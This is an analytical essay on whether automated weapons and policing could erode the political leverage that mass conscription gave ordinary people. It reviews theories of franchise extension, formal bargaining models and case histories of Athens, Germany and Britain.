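# Would Automated Armed Force Weaken Ordinary People's Political Bargaining Power?

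## The claim that mass armies won ordinary people political rights

Many historians and political scientists hold that ordinary people won the vote, and later heavier taxes on the rich, partly because governments needed them as soldiers. Revolutionary France is an early example. In autumn 1792 the revolutionaries abolished the distinction between "active" citizens, who were taxpayers of some substance and could vote, and "passive" citizens, who could not. Propertyless wage-earners could now vote if they swore to defend the nation and its constitution, though servants, criminals and vagabonds were still excluded. By April 1793 the government had gone to war with Austria, Prussia, Sardinia, Great Britain, Holland and Spain, and was demanding a quota of troops from each locality. According to the sociologist Charles Tilly in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, the main justification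 for extending the vote was that men liable for military service ought to help choose the government for which they risked their lives.

Many men resisted military service even after gaining the vote. The call for troops in March 1793 set off a rising in the west, the Vendée, and much smaller trouble elsewhere. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, one resident complained that an armed crowd had marched through the street shouting for the death of the "patriots", the regime's supporters, for exposing citizens to the risk of being killed. A few years later, almost every district south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as missing. Manhood suffrage itself lapsed, and Tilly dates its lasting return to 1848.

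The general claim has four steps. A state needs a large share of its people to fight. Those people can withhold effort by dodging the draft, deserting, fighting badly or rebelling. Rulers therefore give them the vote or tax the rich in return for their cooperation, and these gains last after the war ends. The people's leverage is the harm they can do to those in power by withholding cooperation or resisting. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A state that can hire foreigners or buy machines has less need of its own people, and one that can easily catch and punish deserters has less reason to fear desertion. A state may also reward people with wages or plunder instead of the vote, or grant the vote and later take it back, as happened in France.

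*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) defines conscription by five conditions: the law makes military service a duty, those who serve are citizens, they leave their usual work only temporarily, the state punishes refusal, and any pay is nominal. Sparta did not have conscription in this sense, because its men were permanently soldiers. Strictly speaking, the French levy of March 1793 does not qualify either, since localities could fill their quotas with volunteers and a man could buy a replacement. Ingesson and colleagues compare conscription to a tax collected in labour. A state that instead hires soldiers at market wages has a much weaker reason to offer political rights as well.

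The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote, and a franchise extension gives that right to a group that lacked it. Progressive taxation means tax rates that rise with income or wealth, and the top marginal rate is the rate on the highest slice of income. Mass mobilization means putting a large share of the population into the armed forces for a war. Some studies of taxation set the threshold at 2 percent of the population.

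### Four reasons why rulers might pay

Scholars who accept that mass armies won ordinary people political rights disagree about why rulers would grant them, and they often mix several explanations together. The simplest is the exchange channel, also called the quid pro quo mechanism, in which rulers grant rights to get willing soldiers. People without a vote may regard a law that sends them to war as illegitimate, and giving them the vote removes that grievance. Governments can target this offer quite precisely. In the United States in the 1860s, foreigners who formally declared that they meant to become citizens gained the right to vote and also became liable to the draft. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have since modeled the exchange formally.

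In the threat channel, rulers grant rights because they fear the soldiers they have armed. Conscription brings together large numbers of armed men, who may turn against an unpopular government. Ingesson and colleagues explain why this danger should peak just after a war. While the enemy is still in the field, soldiers who overthrow their rulers risk then losing to the foreign army. Between the end of the fighting and the end of demobilization, they no longer face that risk and still have their weapons. A frightened monarch might then not only extend the vote but also introduce elections or give up control over who forms the government.

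The fair-burden argument holds that the rich should pay more tax because the state made the poor risk their lives. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage use it to explain the steep taxes of the two world wars. The argument appeals to fairness and doesn't require a threat, but it works only if the people it persuades have some power over taxation. It therefore seems better suited to explaining how people used the vote than how they got it.

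The refusal channel is the restraint rulers face because the soldiers and police they would send against the public may refuse to go. General George C. Marshall had a similar idea in mind when he warned the US Congress, after the Second World War, about a large standing army at the disposal of schemers: "The citizen-soldier is the guarantee against such a misuse of power." West Germany built its army around the same idea, the "citizen in uniform".

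These explanations come apart in what they lead one to expect.

| Channel | Who gains | When | If the mass army goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Men liable for service, and few others | Mostly during the war | No reason to extend rights further; old rights need some other defence |
| Threat | Whoever can credibly revolt; reforms may go well beyond the vote | Mostly just after the war | Rulers can try to take concessions back, unless people can organize without an army |
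| Fair-burden | Poorer people generally, through taxes on the rich | During a mass war and while the sacrifice is fresh | Support for high top rates fades |
| Refusal | Anyone the state might coerce, including people who never served | At any time, most visibly in crackdowns and attempted coups | Persists while human beings do the coercing |

The timing of a franchise extension does not settle why it was granted. Levy (2012) notes in *Rewarding Sacrifice* that states sometimes reward soldiers during a war to get them to fight and sometimes afterwards to compensate them, and that a postwar reward may also be meant to encourage service in the next war. An extension in the year after an armistice could therefore come from a frightened government or from one compensating people for their service. Who gained the vote is a better test. Levy counts the extension of the vote to women after wars as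 evidence that sacrifice earns rights, but very few states conscripted women, so a strict exchange of rights for military service does not explain it. Either "sacrifice" has to include that of soldiers' families, or something other than soldiering explains the change.

The last column matters most for a world of automated armies, and it is also the least settled. If rulers grant rights only in exchange for military service, they have no reason to maintain those rights once the soldiers have served. The vote is unusual, however, because it gives the people who receive it some say over whether they keep it. The logic of exchange does not establish whether that say is enough once rulers no longer need soldiers.

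### Enemies abroad and the population at home

States use armed force for two purposes, and people often confuse them when arguing about soldiers and democracy. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) distinguishes war making, which means eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the state's territory, from state making, which means doing the same to rivals inside it. For a long time the same armed men did both. European governments later built police forces that were separate from their armies and answered to the state rather than to local lords.

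The exchange channel and the fair-burden argument depend on foreign war, so both weaken if a government can beat its enemies with few soldiers, even if every police officer is still human. Refusal depends mainly on the need for human soldiers and police at home, so it could survive a fully robotic front line. The threat channel depends on both foreign war and conditions at home, since a foreign war gathers and arms the men who might then revolt at home. Automated force, meaning weapons, surveillance and policing systems that do work soldiers or police used to do, could therefore remove one kind of leverage and leave another in place for years.

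In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender argue that twentieth-century weapons such as tanks and aircraft made the mass army obsolete, so governments no longer had to trade representation for conscripts. They argue that these weapons also allowed a small loyal force to hold off a large unarmed crowd. However, armies in both world wars used tanks and aircraft alongside millions of conscripts, so an expensive new weapon does not shrink armies as soon as it appears.

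In Tilly's account, European rulers built their armies through long struggles with their own subjects, and the bargains they struck left them exposed to courts, assemblies and withdrawals of credit. Many states that emerged from decolonization got their armies from foreign patrons instead. Their officers rose without having to bargain with the population, and Tilly thought this produced militaries that overshadowed everything else in the country. A government that bought its force ready-made from a handful of technology firms would be in a similar position towards its citizens. But it would depend on those firms, so some of the power to withhold cooperation would pass from soldiers to the AI owners, the companies and individuals who control the most capable AI systems and the computers they run on.

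### The idea from Aristotle to *Forged Through Fire*

The idea that a state's constitution depends on its kind of army goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics*, which matched regimes to branches of the armed forces. Aristotle held that country suited to cavalry tends towards a strong oligarchy, because only rich men can afford to keep horses. Heavy infantry also favours the better-off, though less sharply. He called light troops and the navy, which draw on the poor, wholly democratic. Elsewhere he wrote that horsemen ruled the first Greek states after the kings, because infantry was useless without discipline and nobody yet knew how to drill it. His reasoning describes the threat channel, and it is about civil conflict much more than foreign war. Lightly armed poor men can beat cavalry and heavy infantry in a fight inside the city, so an oligarchy that recruits them "raises a power against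 itself". As a countermeasure, he advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light troops.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the idea measurable in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) with the military participation ratio, the share of the whole population that the state uses for military purposes. A country of 40 million with 2 million people in uniform has a ratio of 5 percent. Andreski expected societies with high ratios to be less unequal because military organization works "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power" (quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005). Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2024) gives a close equivalent of the ratio for 1816 to 2016. The political scientist Max Margulies uses much the same quantity in *Drafting restraint* to ask whether conscription makes governments slower to start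 wars.

The participation ratio measures how many people a state uses, and only loosely what they can demand. Andreski knew this, and treated the ease of suppressing people as a separate cause of inequality. He thought the growing superiority of organized forces over unarmed populations would make even the population of the whole world fairly easy to hold down. Levy makes a different correction. He treats the rights that a group gets for its service as an exchange rate, which varies with the participation ratio, the level of outside threat, and how far a society regards soldiering as the mark of a citizen. On his account, the same sacrifice can win substantial rights in one country and very few in another.

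In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the newspaper *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell focused on weapons rather than the number of soldiers. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical ones. People who quote this rule tend to omit his condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it. He thought only three or four countries could build the atomic bomb, and that it might rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt".

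Orwell's rule and the exchange channel imply different outcomes for the first half of the twentieth century. The dominant weapons of the period were expensive, which under Orwell's rule should have favoured despots. Yet states also needed enormous numbers of people to fight with them, and many states extended the vote and taxed the rich. The rule is about who could win an uprising and barely covers whom a government needs for a foreign war.

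Others have built on Tilly's account of bargaining between rulers and their populations. From about 1750, European armies and navies grew so large that mercenaries became less attractive, and rulers turned to their own populations for troops and for the taxes to pay them. People resisted, passively or in open revolt. Officials repressed some, persuaded others and struck deals with the rest, and those deals gave citizens rights they could enforce. Soldiering was only part of Tilly's explanation. Among the things democracy depends on, he attributed broad citizenship to recruiting large forces at home, taxation and alliances between classes. He traced binding consultation, where rulers must heed their citizens, to taxation and civilian control of the army. Mussolini and Hitler, he observed, also stressed the bonds of citizenship, so a mass army could evidently produce broad membership in the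 nation without giving people a say in its government. Tilly said his earlier essay carried "no evidence worthy of the name".

The fullest recent statement of this claim is *Forged Through Fire*, by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth. The Claremont Review of Books quotes a short version of the argument, that governments desperate for manpower may have to "pay more attention to the common man". The book traces this from Athens and Rome through the Middle Ages, when heavy cavalry needed few peasants and aristocrats kept their power, to the gunpowder armies that needed large numbers of infantry. In passages reproduced by Marginal Revolution, the book argues that the modern democratic republic came out of wars that required both men and money, so rulers had to satisfy the poor with inclusion and the rich with secure property. These wars had to be severe enough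 to require everyone's participation but small enough to survive, and the book places them in a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had working administrations.

Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Communist China pose an obvious problem for this thesis, since all three raised vast armies without conceding real elections. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth attribute this to fear, economic promises and national pride, and add that such regimes acknowledged democracy's appeal by claiming to be a better form of it. These cases show that rulers who need soldiers can get them without granting political rights, so the need for soldiers is not sufficient to win those rights.

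Ferejohn and Rosenbluth worry about the reverse case, in which governments no longer need ordinary people to fight. In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn says that the end of conscription, professional armies, automation, robotics and remote warfare make ordinary people "less important to defending the homeland". He fears that democracy may atrophy unless governments need mass participation for something else, and the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel has since extended that fear to work in general. The implications of drones depend on which version of the idea one holds. A small drone can be cheap and simple, so by Orwell's rule it should help the weak, at least until someone develops a countermeasure. For Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, the price matters less than the number of people a government must persuade to fight, and a cheap machine that does the work of ten soldiers reduces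 that number.

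## Models of why rulers trade votes for soldiers

A government that needs willing soldiers could offer them money and keep its power, so any theory that rulers traded votes for soldiers has to explain why money was not enough. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer an explanation based on a mathematical model of what each side would do, given who can act, in what order and for what gain. They argue that soldiers have good reason to doubt that a promise of money will be kept once the danger has passed, and less reason to doubt a grant of the vote.

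### Why soldiers might not believe a promise of money

In the model, a rich minority, the elite, governs at the start, and a poorer majority does all the fighting. In any period the country is at war, in "unstable peace" or in "stable peace". Unstable peace always follows a war, and a new war is fairly likely then but less likely in stable peace. The country wins a war if enough soldiers fight hard and loses otherwise. After a defeat, the enemy permanently takes a fixed share of everyone's income.

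Fighting hard costs each soldier something, and the state catches only some of those who shirk. One man's effort does not change the result of a war, so he will leave the fighting to others unless he has something of his own to lose. In the model, he stands to lose his government benefits. The state taxes all income at one rate, pays everyone the same sum, and permanently cuts off anyone it catches shirking. A soldier fights hard if

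chance of getting caught × present value of the future payments he would lose ≥ cost of his effort.

Suppose a soldier would need 10 to make up for the effort of fighting hard, and the state catches half of all shirkers. The future payments he would lose if caught must then be worth at least 20 to him. Only the payments he expects after the war motivate him, because he keeps this year's payment however he fights.

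At the start of each period, everyone learns whether the country is at war. In peacetime the elite can hand over power at once. In wartime it cannot change the constitution, but it can promise to do so when the war ends. It also announces taxes and payments. The soldiers then decide how hard to fight, the country wins or loses, and the state denies payments to the shirkers it has caught. A wartime elite can offer nothing and lose, promise regular payments while keeping power, or promise the vote. A democracy in this model always sets the highest workable tax, because the poorer majority gains from it. The elite would much rather keep power and make the payments itself, if the soldiers would believe its promise to pay.

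The elite may not keep paying soldiers after a war, because its only reason to do so is fear that they will refuse to fight in the next one. During a long peace, another war is unlikely to come soon, and the elite may save more by stopping payment than it expects to lose. Soldiers can foresee this while the war is still on. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the elite would gain by binding itself to pay later but has no way to do so. Granting the vote avoids the problem because the elite has to keep its word only once, just after the war, when another war is likely enough to make breaking it dangerous. From then on the majority sets taxes, including in peacetime.

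The argument depends on the risk of war varying during peacetime. If that risk were constant, soldiers who could trust the elite to grant the vote could also trust it to keep paying them, and the vote would add nothing. The argument also depends on soldiers remembering a broken promise and refusing to fight the next war. Without that punishment, the elite would never concede anything after an armistice.

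In the model, greater danger does not always lead to more democracy. If the elite would lose little from defeat, it prefers to risk losing. If defeat would be ruinous, fear makes the elite keep its promises to pay soldiers even in quiet years, so soldiers trust those promises and the elite keeps its power. The elite grants the vote only between these extremes, and only if fighting is a heavy enough burden on soldiers. If the burden is light, modest payments are enough and the elite never has to give up power.

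Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, gave its people social reforms without real democracy. Prussia had enemies on several sides and no natural borders. It abolished serfdom in 1807, and Bismarck's Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883. Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, extended the vote instead. However, Ticchi and Vindigni infer the size of each threat from geography, already knowing how each country turned out. The First World War also fits their explanation badly. In 1917, when Germany was in extreme danger, the Kaiser promised that equal suffrage would follow the war, although the model implies that a promise of money should have been enough.

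### Buying off a revolution

The commitment problem can arise without a foreign enemy, and Acemoglu and Robinson had already used it in a model with no army in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In that model, the poor majority can revolt and seize the country's capital stock, which destroys part of it and leaves the elite with nothing. The poor are usually too disorganized to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war, they become able to. Both sides see whether revolt is possible, the elite then either extends the vote or sets a tax, and the poor decide whether to revolt.

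If the elite offers money, the payments stop as soon as the danger passes. The poor therefore weigh a short run of payments against permanent ownership of what survives a revolution. If the payments are too small to satisfy them, the elite extends the vote, and a poor voter sets the tax from then on. Oddly, this also means that frequent threats make the vote less likely, because workers who could revolt almost every year would receive payments almost every year and would have little need of the vote to secure them.

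Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since corrected the paper, changing the formal statement of this result. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) responded by treating democratization as a matter of degree, whereas the original paper treated it as all or nothing. The exact cut-off between paying and enfranchising therefore deserves less weight than the reasoning about broken promises.

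This model also covers Germany, but with a different explanation. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, so its elite faced a constant threat at home and could make believable promises of welfare. Workers in Britain and France were less organized, and they got the vote. In both models, a constant threat makes promises of money believable. The threat comes from Germany's neighbours in the other model and from its Social Democrats in this one, so the German case cannot decide between them.

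In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nobody has to serve in an army, so automated force would weaken the people's leverage only if it were used at home. The model assumes that any revolution the poor attempt will succeed, and automated policing would undermine that assumption.

The evidence for the revolution story is strongest for nineteenth-century Europe. *Workers of the World, Unite!* reports strong statistical support for it between 1820 and 1938. The British case is more disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister, telling Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence.

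### Letting poorer voters set the military budget

An elite might want poorer people to vote even if it had no use for them as soldiers and no fear of them as rebels. In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016) model countries that compete for territory by buying arms. Each country gets a share of the territory equal to its share of total military strength. A flat-rate income tax pays for the arms. A poor voter pays less than a rich one towards the same arms and, by assumption, gets an equal share of the benefit, so he wants the country to buy more.

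Giving poorer people the vote commits a country to spending more on arms than its elite would choose. Rivals who see this may cut their own spending, because the same money now buys them less advantage. This is strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to someone whose known preferences will change how others behave. In one numerical example, three countries each have an average income of 1. Adjusted for how well each country turns money into weapons, the median voter's income is 0.4 in the leading country and 0.5 in the others. The leading country extends the vote until that figure falls to about 0.17, while the others stop at about 0.48. A weaker country has less to gain from extending the vote, and in a contest between two unequal countries, the weaker one's leaders would prefer someone richer to set the budget.

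Vesperoni and Wärneryd apply the delegation model to Britain's Reform Act of 1867. They quote Benjamin Disraeli, who steered the act through Parliament, saying that the working classes were proud of the empire and wished to maintain it. But he was speaking to Conservative supporters five years after the act passed. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the same act by unrest, including the Hyde Park riots of July 1866. They doubt that Disraeli was chasing votes, since the act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strong. He lost the next election. Democracies' heavy spending on arms also gives the delegation model some support, but the biggest spenders among them are rich as well, and wealth alone might explain the spending.

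Soldiers' effort plays no part in this model, so replacing soldiers with machines does not by itself weaken the reason for letting poorer people vote. If weapons became cheaper for every country in the same proportion, each country in the model would buy more of them and spend as much as before. A country with unusually good machines would be stronger, and its elite would have more reason to extend the vote. The argument would fail if poorer people no longer shared in the gains from military power, or if the elite could commit the country to high spending in some other way.

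### Do rulers calculate like this?

All three models assume that rulers see their position clearly and choose reform because it serves them. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) checked this against 270 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of democratization. The explanation that rulers wanted to motivate citizens to fight probably or very probably fitted about 5 percent of cases on average, and no more than 8 percent under any definition. The explanation that rulers were committing to redistribution to prevent revolution also fitted about 5 percent. In about 74 percent, rulers' mistakes probably helped bring about democracy, often while they were trying to prevent it.

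These figures are evidence against the claim that countries usually become democratic by trading votes for soldiers. They are weaker evidence against a similar claim limited to the era of mass armies, because many of the episodes date from after 1963 and Treisman found that theories of deliberate choice did somewhat better before 1927. He also chose not to use definitions of democracy that require votes for women, whose enfranchisement Ticchi and Vindigni count as a reward for work in wartime factories. Treisman classified the episodes using his own judgment, but a research assistant who independently coded 14 of them mostly agreed with him.

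He records that in about a quarter of cases, a ruler made the avoidable mistake of alienating the army or security services. Machines have no grievances over pay or promotion, so a ruler who relied on them would have fewer chances to make that mistake.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the bargain. An elite has wealth of 100 and loses all of it if defeated. Its chance of winning is 0.8 if its soldiers are willing to fight and 0.4 if they are not. Granting the vote makes them willing but costs the elite 25 in higher taxes. For simplicity, there is only one war, and the soldiers believe the promise of a vote.

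| Choice | Chance of victory | Wealth kept after victory | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, unwilling soldiers | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| Vote, willing soldiers | 0.8 | 75 | 60 |
| No vote, machines costing 10 | 0.7 | 90 | 63 |
| No vote, machines costing 20 | 0.7 | 80 | 56 |

Without machines, the elite grants the vote because it can expect 60 with willing soldiers and only 40 with unwilling ones. With machines that have a 0.7 chance of winning and cost *c*, it can expect 0.7 × (100 − *c*), which is more than 60 when *c* is below 100 − 60/0.7, or about 14.3. Above that cost, the elite still prefers willing soldiers, though machines are better than unwilling soldiers up to a cost of about 42.9.

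The elite may choose machines even if they fight less well than the soldiers they replace. At a price of 10, it accepts a 30 percent chance of losing everything, up from 20 percent with soldiers, because it no longer has to pay for democracy. A small drop in price can also change the outcome suddenly. At a price of 15, machines are worth 59.5 to the elite, and it grants the vote. At 14, they are worth 60.2 and it does not, so the population can no longer trade military service for the vote, even though the elite is barely better off.

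The amount the elite would lose under democracy matters as much as the price of machines. If it would lose only 10 by granting the vote, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 90 = 72, more than it could expect from even free machines with a 0.7 chance of victory. An elite that expects to lose little from majority rule therefore has less reason to look for a substitute. In the original example, where the elite loses more than 15 by granting the vote, it would rather promise the soldiers money costing 15 and expect 68. It has to offer the vote because of the commitment problem, since the soldiers would not trust a promise of money.

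### Taking the vote back

The calculation above does not describe the position of most people in today's democracies, because they already have the vote. Taking it away has a separate cost for the elite, which may face strikes and riots, a damaged economy, or officers who refuse to take part. This cost is *k*, again in units of the elite's wealth.

If the machines cost 10, the elite would not grant the vote, because relying on the machines yields 63 and granting the vote yields 60. If people already have the vote, withdrawing it and relying on the machines yields 0.7 × (90 − *k*), which exceeds 60 only if *k* is below about 4.3. A fairly small amount of expected trouble would therefore stop the elite from withdrawing the vote, even though it would now refuse to grant it.

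That protection changes if the machines become much better. Suppose they win with probability 0.95 and still cost 10. A democracy would now use them too, and the elite could expect 0.95 × (75 − 10) = 61.75. If the elite withdrew the vote, it could expect 0.95 × (90 − *k*), which is more whenever *k* is below 25, the cost of democracy. Soldiers no longer affect the comparison, so whether citizens keep the vote depends entirely on how much trouble they and their allies could cause.

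Neither of the models built on the commitment problem considers whether rulers might later take the vote back. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite which has conceded democracy can never regain power, even by a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can rescind voting rights, arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and political parties have formed. Both results depend on this assumption, because the vote is worth more than a promise of money only if it is harder to take back. If soldiers expect that machines will make the vote easy to take back within a few years, the offer of a vote will motivate them less now, while the state still needs them.

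*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) drops that assumption and lets the elite end majority rule by a coup. A coup causes a one-off loss to the economy, and the elite goes ahead if it expects to lose more under majority rule. Inequality makes a coup more attractive because it leads the majority to vote for higher taxes. The majority would like to promise low taxes to keep the elite loyal, but now the majority is the side that cannot bind itself. In Argentina, universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and fell to a coup in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946, fell to a coup in 1955, returned in 1973, fell again in 1976 and returned in 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the threat of a coup often limits taxes even where no coup happens. If machines made it easier to take the vote away, citizens could therefore lose some of what it brings them even while elections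 continued.

The size of *k* also depends on who controls the weapons. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, find that a strong military threatens a new democracy until the military is reformed, though its role in national defence may help democracy to last. In the models, automated armies most threaten existing voting rights when the same machines can also suppress resistance to removing those rights. Historical data are needed to show whether voting rights have in practice outlived the draft.

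### When machines need soldiers

The machines in the example so far replace soldiers, but many weapons make willing soldiers more valuable, as tanks and aircraft did with conscripts in the world wars. Suppose new equipment raises the chance of victory to 0.95 with willing soldiers, but only to 0.45 with unwilling ones, who maintain it badly and abandon it under fire. Leaving aside what the equipment costs, the elite can now expect 0.95 × 75 = 71.25 if it grants the vote and 45 if it refuses. The advantage of granting the vote has grown from 20 to about 26, and the elite would give up slightly more to get a willing army.

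This helps the general population only while the army stays large. If new equipment lets a tenth of the soldiers do the same work, the elite can pay that tenth very well for less than democracy would cost. Professionals also have less need to trust the government, because they are paid monthly and can leave if the money stops. Ticchi and Vindigni restrict their theory to mass armies and exclude volunteer forces. Skilled drone crews might have plenty of leverage but no reason to use it to win votes for anyone else.

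Machines could weaken the bargain even if the army stayed large. Effort is less of a burden for a soldier who operates a weapon from a safe distance, and equipment that logs everything he does makes shirking easier to detect. Under the condition for effort given earlier, either change means that smaller payments can keep him fighting. Smaller payments are easier to promise credibly, so the elite has less need to offer the vote.

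The workers who build, supply and repair an automated army might gain leverage. Ticchi and Vindigni define military effort broadly enough to include women who took over factory jobs from conscripted men, and by that definition these workers are part of the war effort too. A government that needed a great many of them would have some of the same reasons to bargain with them as with soldiers. How far their leverage replaces that of soldiers depends on how many workers the machines require and whether other machines can do their work.

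## Case histories of military service and the vote

Case histories provide three kinds of evidence for testing the four channels: the order of events, which groups gained the vote, and what politicians said at the time. The politicians' statements are the least reliable, because a politician who gives in to a threat has good reason to present the concession as gratitude.

### Athens and its rowers

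An anonymous writer whom scholars call the Old Oligarch gave one of the earliest surviving versions of the argument in *Constitution of the Athenians*. He opposed Athenian democracy and thought that the city favoured its worst people, but he accepted that the poor were right to have more than the rich because they crewed the warships. He wrote that steersmen, boatswains, lookouts and shipwrights made Athens strong, far more than its heavy infantry did. *The Old Oligarch* (2012) dates the treatise to after 446 BC and probably before 424.

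Athenian democracy began in about 508 BC, when Cleisthenes reorganized the citizen body, some 25 years before Athens built the large fleet that beat the Persians at Salamis in 480. The military importance of the rowers therefore cannot explain how the democracy began, though it may explain why Athens later became more democratic. Aristotle made that weaker claim in the *Politics*, where he wrote that the common people who manned the fleet gained the lead in the state through their victory at Salamis.

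The same war also strengthened the rowers' opponents. Aristotle, in *Athenian Constitution*, reports that the Areopagus, an aristocratic council, took control of the state after the Persian wars because it had made the battle of Salamis possible. It kept control until about 461, when the politician Ephialtes cut its powers. Pericles cut them again and introduced pay for jurors, which let poor men afford to serve. Aristotle attributed the people's growing ambition to the naval victory, but Ephialtes' reform came nearly twenty years after the battle. That is a long delay for a bargain struck in an emergency, and it is easier to understand if the rowers' influence came from the navy that Athens kept at sea afterwards.

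Rowing in the Athenian navy did not earn non-citizens the vote. The classicist David Rosenbloom describes naval lists that rank citizen rowers above the foreigners and slaves who rowed in the same ships. Foreigners rowed for wages, and in Thucydides the city's enemies plan to lure them away with better pay. Athens thus hired some of its rowers while it was giving poor citizens more power, and paid jury service may even have drawn some of those citizens away from rowing.

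The clearest evidence of the crews' political power comes from 411 BC, when a group of oligarchs called the Four Hundred seized power in Athens while the fleet was at Samos. In Rosenbloom's account, the crews set up their own democratic government, removed commanders they suspected of collusion, and resolved to defend the old constitution. The Four Hundred fell within months, though a naval defeat off Euboea also hurt them. This is an example of the threat channel defending rights that people already had, and it depended on the oligarchs having no other navy.

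### Germany's two franchises

Northern Germans were voting under universal male suffrage by 1867, four years before the date given in accounts that treat the German vote as a product of the Franco-Prussian War. On 9 April 1866, about two months before going to war with Austria, Prussia had called for a German parliament elected by all men. In the proposal, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Prussia's Federal Reform Proposal*, the government argued that universal suffrage would serve "the conservative principle" better than any other system. Bismarck wanted the support of liberals and nationalists in other German states, and he knew that Austria could not accept such a parliament.

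After Prussia won, the new North German Confederation held its first election on 12 February 1867 and a second later that year. A law of May 1869 codified the voting system, and the German Empire adopted it in 1871, when it reached the southern states. *Electoral Law for the Reichstag of the North German Confederation* gives the vote to men of 25 and over, but excludes men on poor relief and suspends the vote for soldiers and sailors on active service. That suspension is odd if the vote was a reward for soldiers, though it affected few conscripts because most had finished active service by 25.

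None of the four channels explains this extension well. War was the occasion for it, but Bismarck was using the vote against a rival government and against his liberal opponents at home. He did not need it to recruit soldiers, since Prussia had had general conscription since 1814.

From 1849 Prussia elected the lower house of its own parliament under a three-class franchise, which sorted voters by the tax they paid. Each class paid a third of the tax and chose a third of the electors, so a few rich men had as much voting power as the mass of the poor. This system survived the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71. For half a century a Prussian conscript had an equal vote for the national parliament and a very unequal one for his state's. His military service cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

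The First World War finally threatened the Prussian franchise. According to the introduction to *Bethmann Hollweg on Constitutional Reform* (1917), growing turmoil on the left had convinced the chancellor by March 1917 that he had to make some gesture towards reform. In *Wilhelm II's "Easter Message"* (1917), issued on 7 April, the Kaiser declared that the achievements of the whole people left no room for the three-class system. He promised direct and secret voting but did not mention equal voting until a further decree in July. He also postponed any change until "our warriors have returned home".

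The Kaiser's promise was an attempt at exchange, made under pressure from below, and it failed because the Prussian lower house had to pass the law. Its members owed their seats to the old system, and they voted equal suffrage down in 1918. Sailors at Kiel mutinied at the start of November, the monarchy collapsed, and on 12 November a revolutionary government announced equal suffrage for men and women from the age of 20. The timing suits the threat channel, although the old rulers did not concede equal suffrage in time to save themselves, and it was introduced by the people who overthrew them.

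### Britain's act of 1918

Britain had no conscription until 1916, but Parliament had already widened the male franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In 1912 the government introduced a bill to give nearly all men the vote, but dropped it in January 1913 after a dispute over amendments on women's suffrage. Votes for the remaining working men were therefore on the agenda before the war.

The war made the old voter registration rules unworkable. Peplow (2018) explains in *The Representation of the People Act, 1918* that to register, a man generally had to own or rent property and to have lived there for twelve months. Millions of men had left home for the forces or for war work, and an election without them looked unjust and even unpatriotic. An election was also overdue. The historian Brian Walker calls the war a vital factor in the reforms but describes its consequences as "more nuanced than is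 commonly assumed".

A cross-party conference chaired by the Speaker agreed on a compromise, and the Commons approved it in March 1917 by 341 votes to 62. On 22 May the Home Secretary, Sir George Cave, explained the resulting bill to MPs, arguing that the spirit all classes had shown in the war made a revival of the old class feeling impossible (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1917). He added that admitting new voters since 1832 had brought Britain contentment and spared it the turmoil seen in almost every other European country. Made two months after the fall of the Tsar, that remark at least hints at the threat channel.

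Cave proposed that servicemen vote wherever they would have qualified but for the war, so that men would not lose a vote by leaving home. Critics wanted every soldier and sailor to have the vote because he was serving, and one predicted that fewer than 5 percent would get it under the bill. Major Hunt later complained that Cave had refused to accept that having fought entitled men to the vote (Hansard, 1917). By then other MPs were pushing to tie the vote to service. In June Colonel Leslie Wilson had moved to lower servicemen's voting age to 19, arguing that the state thought them old enough to fight, and the final act made that change.

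The act became law on 6 February 1918, nine months before the armistice. UK Parliament's *The vote for some* puts the electorate at 7.7 million before the act (28 percent of adults in 1910) and 21.4 million after it (78 percent of adults in 1919). Peplow puts the earlier electorate at 7.9 million, and Cave gave MPs a figure of 8.36 million from a 1915 return. On any of these figures, the electorate more than doubled.

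Parliament came closest to an explicit bargain when it took the vote away from certain conscientious objectors until five years after the war. The disqualification covered those whom tribunals had exempted from all military service and those whom courts martial had punished for refusing to serve. Cave had proposed seven years, according to the Dominion report *No Vote for Five Years After the War* (1917). An objector could keep his vote if he had done approved war service or work of national importance, under the terms printed in Hansard (1918). During the debate, an opponent quoted the Conservative leader Bonar Law as calling disqualification "a direct deterrent" to the growth of conscientious objection.

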